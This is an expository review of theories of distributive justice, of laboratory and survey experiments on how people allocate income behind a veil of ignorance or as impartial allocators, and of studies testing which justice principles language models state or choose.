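# Distributive justice in language models: the principles they endorse and the choices they make behind a veil of ignorance

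## Four principles of distribution and the veil of ignorance

Distributive justice concerns how the members of a society should share its goods and burdens. Philosophers have argued for several principles, and economists have run experiments to find out which of them people follow. Researchers can now put the same problems to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They can ask a model in general terms which principle is just, and the one it endorses is its *stated principle*. They can also give it a concrete case with numbers, and the distribution it picks or constructs is its *revealed choice*. Comparing the two can show whether a model that says justice favours the worst-off also chooses that way.

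Nobody can answer that without principles precise enough to disagree about a case, and a case on which they do disagree.

### The principles and a menu that separates them

The *utilitarian principle* picks the distribution with the highest total or average welfare, which give the same ranking when the number of people is fixed. *Maximin* picks the distribution whose worst-off person has the most. The *equality principle* picks the distribution with the smallest differences between people. Under the *desert principle*, shares should follow what each person contributed or merits. *Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making* (Kuppler, Kern and colleagues, 2021) lists three things that writers on desert commonly want to reward when people produce something together: how much a person contributed, how hard she worked, and what burdens she bore in doing the work. A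 talented person can contribute a great deal with little effort, so applying the desert principle requires specifying which of these counts.

Experiments also offer human subjects a mixed principle, the *floor constraint*, which is to maximise the average as long as nobody falls below a set minimum. It resembles what Kuppler and colleagues call sufficiency, the view that everybody should have enough and that inequalities above that level do not matter. The floor constraint also requires maximising the average once everybody has the minimum.

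Suppose three people contribute 60, 30 and 10 to a joint project, and someone must choose among four ways of paying them.

| Option | Shares, in order of contribution | Average | Lowest share | Gap, highest to lowest | Picked by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 80, 50, 20 | 50 | 20 | 60 | Utilitarian principle; floor of 15 |
| Q | 50, 35, 30 | 38.3 | 30 | 20 | Maximin; floor of 25 |
| R | 25, 25, 25 | 25 | 25 | 0 | Equality principle |
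| S | 66, 33, 11 | 36.7 | 11 | 55 | Desert principle |

S is the desert option because it pays each person exactly 1.1 times what they put in. The option chosen under the floor constraint depends on how high the floor is, and the principle doesn't specify a height. A floor of 15 rules out only S, and P has the highest average of the remaining options. A floor of 25 also rules out P, whose lowest share is 20, and Q then has a higher average than R.

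Everyone is better off under Q than under R, but the equality principle selects R because only differences between shares count. This is known as the levelling-down objection. Kuppler and colleagues illustrate it with two people who could have 1 and 10, or 1 and 1. Strict equality favours the equal pair although nobody gains by it. R is a harsher case because all three people lose. An egalitarian can answer that equality is only the starting point and that an inequality is justified if it benefits everyone, but that answer gives up strict equality and leads towards Q. Proportional desert has the same problem here, though this is less often noticed. All three people get more under P than under S, but the desert principle ranks S higher because P's shares are out of proportion to the contributions.

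A choice of Q is consistent with both maximin and a floor of 25. To tell them apart, an experimenter would have to add an option like (60, 45, 27), which has an average of 44. Someone following the floor principle would then pick the new option, while someone following maximin would still pick Q. If two principles lead to the same choice from a menu, that choice cannot show which one a person or model is following.

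The numbers are also assumed to represent welfare. *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice* (Arrow, 1973) gives the example of a haemophiliac who needs about 4,000 dollars' worth of treatment a year to be as safe from bleeding as anyone else. With the same income as his neighbour, he is still worse off. *What is the general Welfare* (Manski, 2025) points out that equality of one thing often rules out equality of another. If a medical treatment works better for one group than for another, a planner can equalise the rate of treatment or the rate of recovery, but not both. A menu of payoffs leaves such problems out because it treats one unit as worth the same to everybody.

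### Rawls's case for maximin

People choose behind a *veil of ignorance* when they choose among distributions without knowing which position they will occupy. The American philosopher John Rawls made the device famous in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), where he wanted a fair way to agree on the basic rules of a society. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* explains the need for a veil using John Locke's social contract, which people make knowing their sex, wealth and talents. Locke thought that most of them would give up their equal political rights, leaving a small class of propertied men in charge. Rawls removes the knowledge that produces such bargains. The parties to his agreement know general facts about economics and psychology, but not their own class, race, sex or abilities, or what they value in life.

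Rawls argues that such people would agree on equal basic liberties for everyone, then fair equality of opportunity, and then what he calls the difference principle. This principle applies maximin to economic institutions by requiring economic inequalities to work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged.

To explain why people looking after their own prospects would accept that, Rawls appeals to a rule for decisions under uncertainty, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is best. He concedes that this is normally a bad rule. Someone who followed it would turn down a gamble that pays either 0 or 1,000 in favour of one that pays either 0.001 or 1. But he thinks the rule is reasonable when the chooser has little or no basis for estimating the odds, when the cautious option guarantees a result she can live with and she cares much less about getting more than that, and when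 the other options include results she could not accept. Rawls thinks choosing the ground rules of a society is such a case. The choice is permanent and shapes the rest of a person's life, and a society that simply maximised utility might trade away the liberties of a minority to which she turns out to belong.

Rawls denies the common complaint that he assumes the parties are timid and so arrives at the choice timid people would make. The parties do not know their own attitudes to risk, and he thinks people can be cautious in this one decision without being timid by temperament, just as they can when they buy health insurance. Even someone who loves gambling has a reason to be cautious, since they would not want to be born into a society that forbids it.

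The argument is much stronger against a society that maximises utility with no guarantees than against what Rawls called restricted utility, which secures the basic liberties, fair opportunities and a decent social minimum, and maximises average utility above that. Restricted utility is a philosophical version of the floor constraint. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Argument for the Difference Principle and the Four Stage Sequence*, Rawls came to accept that the cautious decision rule cannot justify the difference principle over restricted utility, because restricted utility no longer threatens anyone with an intolerable outcome.

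His remaining case rests mainly on reciprocity. Moving from Q to P gives the two larger contributors 30 and 15 more and takes 10 from the person with least. A floor of 15 would allow this move, but Rawls's idea of reciprocity rules it out because the better-off may gain only where the worst-off gain too. Whether reciprocity supports that conclusion is still disputed. Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, argues that one natural way of developing the idea supports restricted utility instead, then defends a different account that supports the difference principle.

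"Maximin" refers to both a principle of justice, about what people owe one another, and a decision rule for cautious choosers. Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, calls these "two very different things" and says that he will argue for the principle of justice without relying on the decision rule. Anyone who interprets a choice of Q behind the veil as a judgment about justice must also distinguish the two.

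### Harsanyi's reply

The economist John Harsanyi used the same thought experiment before Rawls did and drew the opposite conclusion. *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality* (Harsanyi, 1975) accepts the veil but rejects maximin, the rule of judging each option by its worst outcome. Harsanyi gives the example of a New Yorker who can take a tedious, badly paid job in the city or an excellent one in Chicago that requires flying out the next day. Under maximin, the New Yorker must turn down the Chicago job because the plane might crash, however small that risk is and however much they want the job. They could also never cross a street, because a car might hit them.

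His own rule is to maximise expected utility. Let a society have *n* members, and let the chooser assume an equal chance, 1/*n*, of being any one of them. If the member in position *i* would have utility $u_i$, then the society is worth

$$\frac{1}{n}u_1 + \frac{1}{n}u_2 + \dots + \frac{1}{n}u_n$$

to the chooser, and that sum is simply the average utility of its members. A rational person behind the veil therefore picks the society with the highest average. On the menu above, and with the payoffs read as utilities, that person values P at 50, Q at 38.3, S at 36.7 and R at 25, and takes P. Harsanyi uses this to define a moral preference. Each of us has personal preferences, which favour ourselves and those close to us, and moral preferences, which are the ones we would have if we thought we might equally well be anybody.

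Rawls objects to assigning probabilities behind the veil of ignorance when the parties have no evidence for them. Harsanyi replies that nobody can avoid doing so. Suppose someone is offered a choice between 100 dollars if a certain candidate wins the next election and 100 dollars if that candidate loses. It would be silly to refuse both, and whichever bet she takes implies that she thinks its outcome is at least as likely as the other. Similarly, a person who chooses as though she will certainly end up at the bottom has in effect assigned that outcome a probability of one or close to it, and Harsanyi sees no justification for such an extreme probability.

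Harsanyi also objects to the difference principle itself. In his example, a doctor has enough antibiotic for only one of two patients with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy, while the other has terminal cancer and would gain a few months of life. Harsanyi says the difference principle would require the doctor to treat the cancer patient because she is worse off, though it is common sense to treat the patient who would recover fully.

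The medical example is less damaging to Rawls than Harsanyi supposes, because Rawls meant the difference principle for the economic institutions of a society whose members all take part in producing its wealth, and he left medical care to other principles. The aeroplane example does not settle much either, since Rawls agreed that the cautious rule fails in everyday decisions and claimed only that choosing a society's ground rules is different. Rawls and Harsanyi still disagree about probabilities, and another example seems unlikely to resolve that. Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, traces this disagreement to two moral ideals. Rawls leaves probabilities out to model autonomy and reciprocity between separate persons, whereas Harsanyi uses equal chances to express an ideal of impersonality, in which everyone's utility goes into one sum.

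An experiment adopts Harsanyi's version of the veil if its instructions include "you have an equal chance of being each of these people." A menu of payoffs also gives the chooser far more information than Rawls would allow. His parties know nothing about the particular society they will join, and they choose principles for institutions, not a division of one sum among three people. If a person or a model picks P from such a menu, the choice is evidence about the chooser but does not refute Rawls.

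### Risk and fairness in one choice

A choice behind the veil is ambiguous evidence of a person's views about justice. Someone who prefers Q to P may think that the worst-off have the strongest claim, or she may have no views about justice and simply not want to be the one who gets 20. The veil is supposed to make her impartial by making her own payoff uncertain, but that uncertainty means her choice also depends on her attitude to risk.

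Arrow shows how completely the two can merge. Let *U* measure how well off a person is. For any positive number *a*, the quantity $-U^{-a}$ goes up whenever *U* does, so it ranks certain outcomes in the same order as *U*. When the chooser maximises its expected value, however, a larger *a* means a stronger aversion to risk. With an equal chance of every position, such a chooser ranks distributions by

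$$W = \left(\sum_i U_i^{-a}\right)^{-1/a}$$

As *a* increases, the smallest *U* dominates the sum, and *W* approaches the position of the worst-off person. Maximin is therefore the limiting case of Harsanyi's procedure, for someone with unlimited aversion to risk. A self-interested chooser with a large enough *a* picks Q over P from the menu without needing any principle of justice.

Rawls complained that utilities derived from choices among gambles reflect people's attitudes to gambling, which have no moral importance. Harsanyi replied that they reflect how much people want things. He argued that if a man pays 5 dollars for a one-in-a-thousand chance of 1,000 dollars, the best explanation is that he badly needs the larger sum and would hardly miss the smaller one, and that a theory of justice ought to take such needs into account. Arrow agrees that average utilitarianism allows for risk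 aversion, since the utility function already includes it. If they are right, the principle that averages *utility* might recommend Q where the principle that averages *money* recommends P. That may be good ethics, but it makes a choice of Q behind the veil harder to interpret. The choice could reflect maximin, a floor of 25, plain caution, or a utilitarian view that the last 10 units matter enormously to a poor person.

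Q gives a higher payoff than R in every position, and P gives a higher payoff than S in every position, so no one who cares only about her own payoff would choose R or S, whatever her attitude to risk. A chooser behind the veil who takes R either values equality for its own sake or has misread the table.

The veil of ignorance is a poor way to test support for desert. Arrow remarks that the belief that people are entitled to what they create is so widespread that he had considerable difficulty persuading economics students it was not self-evident. Rawls never weighs that belief against the others in his argument, because people who do not know their own talents have agreed in advance to treat everyone's talents as a common pool. A test of how much a chooser respects contribution has to let the chooser see who contributed what.

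The usual remedy is an *impartial allocator*, who divides resources among others and receives nothing. (Economists say "spectator", and the idea goes back to the impartial observers of David Hume and Adam Smith.) Because the payoffs are fixed and she has nothing at stake, the allocator cannot choose Q out of fear for her own position. She can also know the contributions, which makes S a meaningful option. Manski gives another reason to study the role separately: under certain conditions, people who care about equity will act in their own interest under a policy someone else has set, but give up some of their own prosperity for equity when they set the policy themselves. Their choices in one role are then a poor guide to their choices in the other. The remedy is still incomplete, because an allocator who picks Q may be following maximin or may be a utilitarian who believes that money does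 more good for those who have least.

This is slightly more complicated for a language model, which receives no payoff in either design. Any caution it shows behind a veil belongs to the role described in the prompt. It may well still be cautious when told that one of the incomes will be its own, because it has learned from a great deal of writing in which sensible people avoid bad gambles.

### How training could separate words from choices

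A model's stated principle may differ from the choices it makes, though the explanations offered here are conjectures. Models first learn to predict text. Passages about justice in general terms often discuss Rawls, fairness and the needs of the worst-off, so a general question about justice tends to produce a similar answer. A table of payoffs looks more like an exercise in economics or game theory, where the expected answer is often the option with the largest total. Developers then train the model to produce more replies like those that people or other models rate highly. Raters can easily tell whether an answer about inequality sounds humane and balanced. They probably see far fewer replies that choose between (80, 50, 20) and (50, 35, 30), and it is harder to judge which choice is better. Feedback may therefore change what a model says about justice more than what it chooses. But feedback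 could also bring the two closer together if it rewards reasoning aloud before answering, since a model that first writes down a principle can use it when choosing. An experimenter who asks for the principle and the choice in the same conversation may therefore find more agreement than one who asks for them separately.

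## What people choose in the original experiments

Rawls and Harsanyi each predicted what people would choose behind a veil of ignorance, but neither tested the prediction. In *Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice*, Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey (1987) gave the choice to students whose pay depended on it, and most of their groups chose the floor constraint. In *Choosing Justice*, Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992) extended the work to 98 sessions at the universities of Manitoba, Maryland and Warsaw and at Florida State University. Tests of language models borrow from the design of these experiments and from later experiments in which people divide other people's earnings.

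### Five students and four principles

Each session had five students. A booklet described four principles. The first was maximin, which it called maximising the floor income. The second was the utilitarian principle with income in place of welfare, which it called maximising the average. The other two were the floor constraint and a *range constraint*, which maximises the average as long as the gap between richest and poorest stays within a set amount. Anyone who chose a constraint had to name a figure for it. Strict equality and desert were not on the list, but groups could add principles of their own.

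The students practised on four distributions of yearly household income, each with five income classes. The averages below assume classes of equal size.

| Distribution | Highest income | Lowest income | Gap | Average | Picked by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $32,000 | $12,000 | $20,000 | $21,600 | Maximising the average |
| 2 | $28,000 | $13,000 | $15,000 | $20,000 | Range constraint of $15,000 |
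| 3 | $31,000 | $14,000 | $17,000 | $21,200 | Floor of $14,000 |
| 4 | $21,000 | $15,000 | $6,000 | $18,200 | Maximin |

After a comprehension test, each student worked alone through four problems. In each, she chose a principle and then drew a slip from a bag. The slip assigned her to an income class, and she received $1 for every $10,000 of income. It also showed what she would have received under the other principles. On the sample slip, a member of the lowest class gets $1.30 under maximin and $0.60 under the principle of maximizing average income.

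The five students then had to agree on one principle for the whole group without seeing the distributions. They knew only that the stakes were higher than before and that the incomes might be quite different, so nobody could calculate the odds of a particular payoff. This uncertainty is closer to Rawls's veil than a table of incomes with equal chances. Discussion lasted about 25 minutes on average and ended in secret ballots. If a group could not agree, the experimenters picked a distribution at random.

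Of the 81 groups that chose a principle, 78% chose a floor constraint, ten groups chose to maximise the average, and only one chose maximin. Only seven of the 83 groups that needed unanimity failed to reach it, all of them in Poland, where the experimenters had mistakenly asked for a vote after five minutes.

In the transcripts, students usually defend a floor as protection against destitution and object to a high one because it would weaken the incentive to work. One of them said of people living on the minimum that "if you want any more you're going to have to work for it." This argument did not fit most sessions, in which a random draw decided everyone's income and no one could earn more by working. The students seem to have been reasoning about their own society, and so they brought in ideas about what people deserve.

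### What the floor constraint hides

The floor constraint was less popular among individuals than the group results suggest. When Frohlich and Oppenheimer first asked 414 students to rank the principles, 57% put the floor constraint first, 20% the highest average, 13% the range constraint and 10% maximin. After the test and the paid problems, just before discussion began, support for the floor constraint was unchanged, but maximin had fallen to 7% and the highest average had risen to 26%. In 74% of the groups that reached unanimity, at least one member preferred a different principle from the one the group adopted. Maximin almost disappeared from the group results partly because a view held by one student in ten will rarely win over a group that has to be unanimous. In two later laboratory experiments on the veil, 13.7% and 9% of people chose as the difference principle requires, so the 10%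 of individuals who ranked maximin first looks more typical than the group result.

The height of the floor matters as much as the choice to have one. Groups set floors from $2,000 to $24,000, with averages between $10,000 and $11,500 at each North American site and nearly $20,000 in Poland. The members' general attitude to redistribution accounted for 44% of the variation. In the practice problem, a floor of $11,000 leads to the same distribution as maximising the average, and a floor of $15,000 leads to the same distribution as maximin. Two groups that both "chose the floor constraint" could therefore disagree about every case in which Rawls and Harsanyi disagree.

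Caution does not seem to explain who supported maximin. Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey measured students' attitudes to risk by asking at what price they would buy one lottery ticket and sell another, then comparing those prices with the tickets' expected values. If people supported maximin to protect themselves, the more risk-averse students should have liked it more. The only correlation was weak (0.167) and in the opposite direction, as students who were more willing to take risks liked maximin slightly more. But few students favoured maximin at all, so there was little variation for risk attitudes to explain.

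The result has less ethical authority than Frohlich and Oppenheimer claim. They argue that students who did not know their future income had to reason impartially, but the students still knew their own talents and prospects outside the laboratory. The worst they could suffer was a small payment, whereas Rawls's case for caution depends on outcomes that a person could not accept. The experimenters tried to meet this objection by running some sessions with lower floors and higher ceilings, and others in which students received a 40-dollar credit and chose how to share out losses from it. They also removed every mention of justice from one set of instructions. These changes cannot have pushed many groups towards maximin, since only one group in the whole programme adopted it. The average floor did not change significantly either, but with three to seven groups on each side, those comparisons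 could have missed a sizeable effect.

### Dividing what other people earned

Students behind the veil had a little money at stake. Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden used impartial allocators instead in *Cutthroat capitalism versus cuddly socialism*. They hired workers online, paired them up, and initially assigned 6 dollars to one worker in each pair and nothing to the other. A thousand Americans and a thousand Norwegians then each decided how much one real pair would receive.

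A third of the allocators learned that a lottery had decided which worker got the 6 dollars. Another third learned that the money had gone to the more productive worker. Both groups could move any whole number of dollars between the workers at no cost. For the remaining allocators, a lottery had also decided who got the money, but the winner lost 2 dollars for every dollar the other worker received, so the possible payments were (6, 0), (4, 1), (2, 2) and (0, 3). The table shows the share of allocators who divided the money equally.

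| What decided the earnings | Cost of redistribution | United States | Norway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luck | None | 53.5% | 78.4% |
| Productivity | None | 15.3% | 35.6% |
| Luck | Half of what the winner gives up | 58.1% | 76.0% |

In the last condition, equality costs a third of the total, and most people in both countries still chose it. Almås and colleagues summarised the choices with the Gini coefficient, which for two people runs from 0 when they receive the same to 1 when one receives everything. Replacing luck with productivity raised the coefficient by 0.195 among Americans and 0.152 among Norwegians. Adding the cost of equality raised it by 0.011 and 0.049 respectively, and neither increase was significant at the 5% level.

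Maximin fits these choices badly. It requires an equal split in all three conditions, because an equal split always gives the poorer worker the most, but only 15.3% of Americans and 35.6% of Norwegians split equally when one worker had produced more. Those percentages are upper limits on the share who followed maximin, because the equality principle requires the same splits and the design cannot distinguish the two.

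Almås and colleagues conclude that their allocators were not utilitarians. Utilitarians should not care why one worker has more. If they think an extra dollar matters more to the worker with less, they will split the money equally when redistribution costs nothing and accept some inequality when it is expensive. The allocators' choices instead depended mostly on why one worker had more, and little on the cost of redistribution. A concern for incentives cannot explain the results either, because the allocators knew that the workers had not heard about the payment before doing the task.

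The desert principle fits people's choices better, but with many exceptions. Almås and colleagues estimate that 37.5% of Americans and 42.5% of Norwegians are *meritocrats*, who accept inequality that comes from productivity but reject inequality that comes from luck. Another 29.4% of Americans and 13.8% of Norwegians are *libertarians*, who leave earnings alone even when luck decided them. *Egalitarians*, who split earnings equally whatever their source, make up 15.3% of Americans and 35.6% of Norwegians, and the rest fit none of these types. Each allocator made only one decision, so the researchers could estimate the share of meritocrats in a population but could not show that any particular person was one. They calculated that share by taking the share of people who gave the productive worker more and subtracting the share, among different people, who gave the lucky worker more. The allocators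 also knew only which worker had produced more, not by how much, so the experiment cannot show whether people want shares in proportion to contributions.

Preuss, Reyes and colleagues (2026), in *Are Elites Meritocratic and Efficiency-Seeking?*, gave much the same task to 271 MBA students at Cornell University. The students left a Gini coefficient of 0.43 when luck had decided the earnings and 0.61 when performance had, compared with 0.29 and 0.57 in a pooled estimate from four representative American samples. The students' coefficient rose by 0.21 when each dollar taken from the winner gave the loser only 50 cents, the same rate that the Americans and Norwegians faced. The apparent indifference of general populations to the cost of redistribution therefore does not carry over to future managers. Only 22.6% of the students counted as meritocrats, and 44.3% fitted none of the three types.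 Many of the unclassified students let a lucky winner keep something extra, though less than they allowed a productive one.

### The same options in a different format

The way allocators are asked to choose can change their choices about as much as the source of the earnings does. In an online experiment in June 2021, American allocators decided whether to redistribute earnings between two workers who had both turned down a safe $1.40 for an even chance of $4 or nothing. One worker had won and the other had lost. In the ordinary version, 106 allocators typed how many points to move from winner to loser, including zero. Another 100 first had to choose between "I want to redistribute" and "I do not want to redistribute", and typed an amount only if they chose to redistribute.

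Both versions allowed the same outcomes, but the share of allocators who moved nothing rose from 12.3% to 38.0%, and the share who divided the money equally fell from 41.5% to 31.0%. The Gini coefficient rose from 0.42 to 0.56, an increase close to the effect of merit in Norway.

People's explanations changed too. About a tenth of the allocators in the ordinary version and about a third in the other version appealed to the rules of the game, for instance by saying that both workers had accepted the gamble. Seeing the option written out may have made it look like a respectable answer or given people a way out of an awkward decision. The ordinary version has a problem too, because 12% of its allocators gave the loser everything. It is hard to think of a principle that would justify this, and some of them had probably misread the task. A percentage from one format is therefore a poor measure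 of how many people believe in equality.

### Caution for oneself and for society

On Harsanyi's account, choosing a society from behind the veil is a gamble over which position in it you will occupy. A person who accepts certain odds for her own life should therefore accept the same odds for a society in which she might be anyone. *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment* (Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues, 2025) compared these two kinds of choice in a survey of 297 people in the United Kingdom.

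The survey described five lives, from one with a wonderful job, close family and daily sport to one of illness, money worries and loneliness. In the personal questions, framed as medical decisions, participants could keep a middling life for certain or take a gamble that would lead to either a better life or a worse one. In the social questions, they acted as policymakers and chose between a policy that gave everybody the middling life and one that made some people better off and others worse off. The policy would also affect the participants, but they did not know how. The chance of the worse life started at 1 in 2 and fell until the participant accepted the risk.

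Suppose someone is indifferent when the chance of the worse life is $p$. If $U_w$, $U_b$ and $U_l$ are the utilities of the better, middling and worse lives, then

$$U_b = pU_l + (1-p)U_w, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{U_b-U_l}{U_w-U_b} = \frac{1-p}{p}.$$

The ratio measures how large the loss seems to a participant relative to the gain, and a value of 1 means they seem equal. Excluding gambles that could end in death, the median ratio was 2.2 for personal decisions and 4.0 for social ones. At those ratios, a participant would accept up to about a 31% chance of the worse life for herself and a 20% chance for society.

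Cooper and colleagues report that 73% of participants were more averse to inequality in society than to risk for themselves. However, the heading in their results table is "greater than or equal", and the odds changed in steps coarse enough to make ties between the two likely, so the share who were strictly more averse to inequality may be lower.

The gap still counts against the idea that people judge a society only as a gamble for themselves. It does not rule out a role for risk, because the two attitudes had a correlation of 0.62. That is much stronger than any correlation in the 1987 experiment, perhaps because Cooper and colleagues asked about risk and inequality in nearly identical questions, while the earlier students priced lottery tickets. A defender of Harsanyi can also reply that a policymaker doesn't know how much other people would mind the worse life, and so chooses cautiously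 for them. Cooper and colleagues suggest something similar. The comparison is also weakened because medical decisions differ from public policy in more than the number of people affected, and because everyone answered personal questions before the social ones. The outcomes were levels of life satisfaction, so the figures do not apply directly to choices about income.

Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, asked people to choose a principle for an AI assistant. They recruited 2,508 participants for five studies and kept 2,101 after exclusions. Each participant joined a tree-harvesting game with three other players, all actually bots, and chose whether the assistant would help the players who started worst off or collect as many trees as possible. In four studies, the odds of favouring the worst-off were 2.2 to 9.3 times as high among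 people who did not know their own position as among those who did. In the fifth study, which replaced the descriptions of the principles with the labels "Principle A" and "Principle B", the difference was not significant. In the first study, references to fairness in participants' explanations accounted for 51.2% of the variation in choices behind the veil, and attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5%, but participants gave their explanations after choosing and may have been justifying their choices. The result is compatible with the earlier preference for a floor constraint, because neither of the two principles on offer was a floor constraint. Laura Weidinger and Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind, in Nautilus' *Who Should Make the Rules That Govern AI?* (2023), call the work a proof of concept with a relatively small number of British participants.

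### A fair human baseline for a model

People's individual rankings, with 57% for the floor constraint and 10% for maximin, are a better baseline for a model that answers alone. The best-known human figure, the 78% of groups that chose a floor constraint, is the wrong baseline because it comes from groups of five who talked for about 25 minutes and in most cases had to agree. The group figure would suit an experiment in which several copies of a model discuss the principles and vote.

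People and models also need to see the same options, in the same words and with the same opportunity to do nothing. Without this, even two groups of people can choose very differently, as the 2021 experiment showed. A researcher who gives a model a separate button for leaving earnings alone, and compares its choices with those of allocators who typed a number, could mistake the effect of the button for a difference in values. Comparisons that use the division problems the economists Dorothea Herreiner and Clemens Puppe gave to people need the same care.

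Any comparison between a model and humans has to specify which population of people. A model that splits lottery winnings equally four times out of five does so about as often as the Norwegians and much more often than the Americans. If it gives up equality to avoid waste, it will look typical of the MBA students but unusual compared with either country's sample.

A hundred answers from one model show how much a single system varies from one run to the next, so they are not equivalent to answers from a hundred people. If nearly all of them are equal splits, the model is more uniform than any of these human samples, and an average would hide that. However, repeated questioning lets researchers put the same model through the luck, merit and cost conditions in separate conversations and see directly whether it behaves as a meritocrat, which Almås and colleagues could not do for any individual.

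Two differences are harder to remove. First, most of the human choices affected real payments, while a model's usually don't, so it would help to have people answer the same questions hypothetically. Second, the full text of *Choosing Justice* is online, and a model trained on it or on the many discussions of it may pick the floor constraint because it has learned the experiment's results. Researchers can reduce that risk by writing new distributions, but they then have to give the new problems to people as well, because the old percentages no longer apply.

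## What models say when asked which principle is just

No survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to have had language models rank principles of justice, as Frohlich and Oppenheimer had their students do, or choose among the maximin, equality, utilitarian and desert principles. The evidence on models' stated principles comes from tests that researchers built for other purposes.

A question about justice can test knowledge of a theory ("What does the difference principle require?"), the ability to apply it ("What would Rawls say about this tax?") or endorsement ("Which of these principles is just?"). A model can answer the first two correctly without endorsing the theory. For example, it can explain maximin perfectly and still pick (80, 50, 20) over (50, 35, 30), the distribution that maximin favors.

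### Rawls and Nozick in a world of shapes

In *Triangles, Justice, and AI*, Asghari and Biały tested whether models know theories of justice and can apply them to a case unlikely to be in their training data. They described a world of sentient two-dimensional shapes, where shapes with fewer angles can join the Highest Council more easily and no shape can influence how many angles it gets. The prompt asked what would make this world just according to Rawls or, in a second version, according to Robert Nozick, a libertarian who thought that any inequality is just if people acquired their holdings fairly and passed them on voluntarily. A Rawlsian answer has to include some benefit for the shapes with many angles, while a Nozickian one can leave the council unchanged if it violates nobody's rights.

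The researchers first checked that four of the models had been trained on text by Rawls and Nozick. They used perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text and has a minimum of 1. A famous passage from Rawls scored between 2.3 and 4.0, one from Nozick between 3.2 and 13.9, and a random quotation from a colleague at least 140. They then graded seven models from late 2024 as they would grade student essays, on recall, application and reflection (whether the answer evaluated and justified itself).

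| Model | Rawls: recall | Rawls: application | Nozick: recall | Nozick: application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gemma 2 27B | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| QwQ 32B Preview | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

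Only QwQ got credit for reflection, and it did so on both philosophers. Its answer compared angles to natural talents and proposed compensating the shapes that had too many. It then corrected itself, because Rawls allows advantages that also benefit the worst-off. A council of triangles and squares might be acceptable if its policies improved the lives of pentagons and hexagons. But the prompt contained no request for reflection, and QwQ's developers had trained it to reason at length, so the grade may reflect its default style more than any limit on what the other models could do.

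The models were less accurate about Nozick. Qwen2.5 credited him with the difference principle and Llama 3.1 8B with maximin. Asghari and Biały think this is probably because Rawls is better known. That could also skew surveys of which principles models endorse, since a model may name Rawls's principle more often simply because its training data discusses that principle more.

The grades are rough. Llama 3.1 8B got full marks for applying Rawls even though it mistook having few angles for a disadvantage, and so proposed giving priority to the shapes that were already advantaged. Qwen2.5 made the same mistake and got a "partly". The case also concerns access to an office, which Rawls puts under fair equality of opportunity, but the graders admired QwQ's reasoning about the difference principle. Because the prompt names the philosopher, none of the answers shows which principle a model would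 itself endorse.

### What questionnaires about morality can show

The second version of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire comes closer to measuring endorsement. Psychologists wrote it for people, and researchers now give it to models too. Its six scales, described in *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025), include equality and proportionality, the idea that rewards should match merit or contribution. Respondents rate 36 statements from 1 to 5 according to how well each describes them. The items in *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) include the claims that society would have fewer problems if incomes were the same and that harder workers should end up with more money.

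The two scales correspond fairly well to the equality and desert principles, but the questionnaire never requires a choice between them. If a model gives both statements a 4, its answers don't show whether it would pay three colleagues equally or by contribution. The questionnaire has no scale for maximin or the utilitarian principle. Studies that use a single fairness score are even less informative. Neuman, Coleman and colleagues (2025) assessed seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and found that most prioritised liberal-leaning values, particularly care and fairness. Supporters of equal pay and supporters of pay by results could both score highly on fairness measured this way.

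Models have also taken the 2020 PhilPapers survey, which asks professional philosophers for their views on the main questions in philosophy. Northeastern University's *What Philosophical Views do AIs Take?* reports that the philosopher David Freeborn found models often agreeing with one another on questions that divide philosophers. Freeborn is cautious about calling the answers beliefs, since a model may be playing a role and may change its answers under pressure in conversation. *How different LLMs answered PhilPapers 2020 survey* asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three other models how they would answer the questions "if you had opinions on them". This wording makes it easier for a model to reply, but it also asks for a role, so the reply describes a hypothetical version of the model. Both exercises cover philosophical views in general, so broad agreement between models does not show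 that they agree about distribution.

*Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (Zhao, Han and colleagues, 2026) separates several ideas of just allocation, but it records which actions models choose, not which principles they endorse. Eleven models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, were given 208 medical cases with two defensible actions and asked to answer with only A or B. When one action stood for justice and the other for a value such as patient autonomy, the models chose justice in 57% to 70% of cases. The paper divides justice into need, equity, equality and overall benefit, and reports that equality accounted for the largest share of the models' choices for justice.

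This result shows that these models tend to protect shared budgets, at least in cases that GPT-4.1 had drafted. It leaves open whether they do so out of support for the equality principle, because the definition of "equality" was unusual. A case counted as "equality" if the question was whether a very expensive therapy was justifiable when it took a disproportionate share of a limited budget. Someone who refuses a treatment costing 2 million dollars a year so that the money can help many other patients may be a utilitarian.

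### Labels, order and forced answers

The format of a question can affect a model's answer even when the list of principles is well designed. Oh and Demberg (2025) measured such effects in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, using dilemmas in which a driverless car's brakes fail and the respondent decides who dies. The dilemmas don't involve sharing resources, but they use the same two-option format as many surveys of moral views.

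An earlier experiment required Llama 2 7B Chat to answer "Case 1" or "Case 2". A later study began by repeating it with the options renamed "(A)" and "(B)". The model then nearly always picked (B) or gave no valid answer, and almost all of its apparent preferences reversed. The earlier scenarios were also unbalanced, because Case 1 favoured the larger group three times as often as Case 2 did. A model with a habit of answering "Case 1" would therefore have appeared to favour saving more lives.

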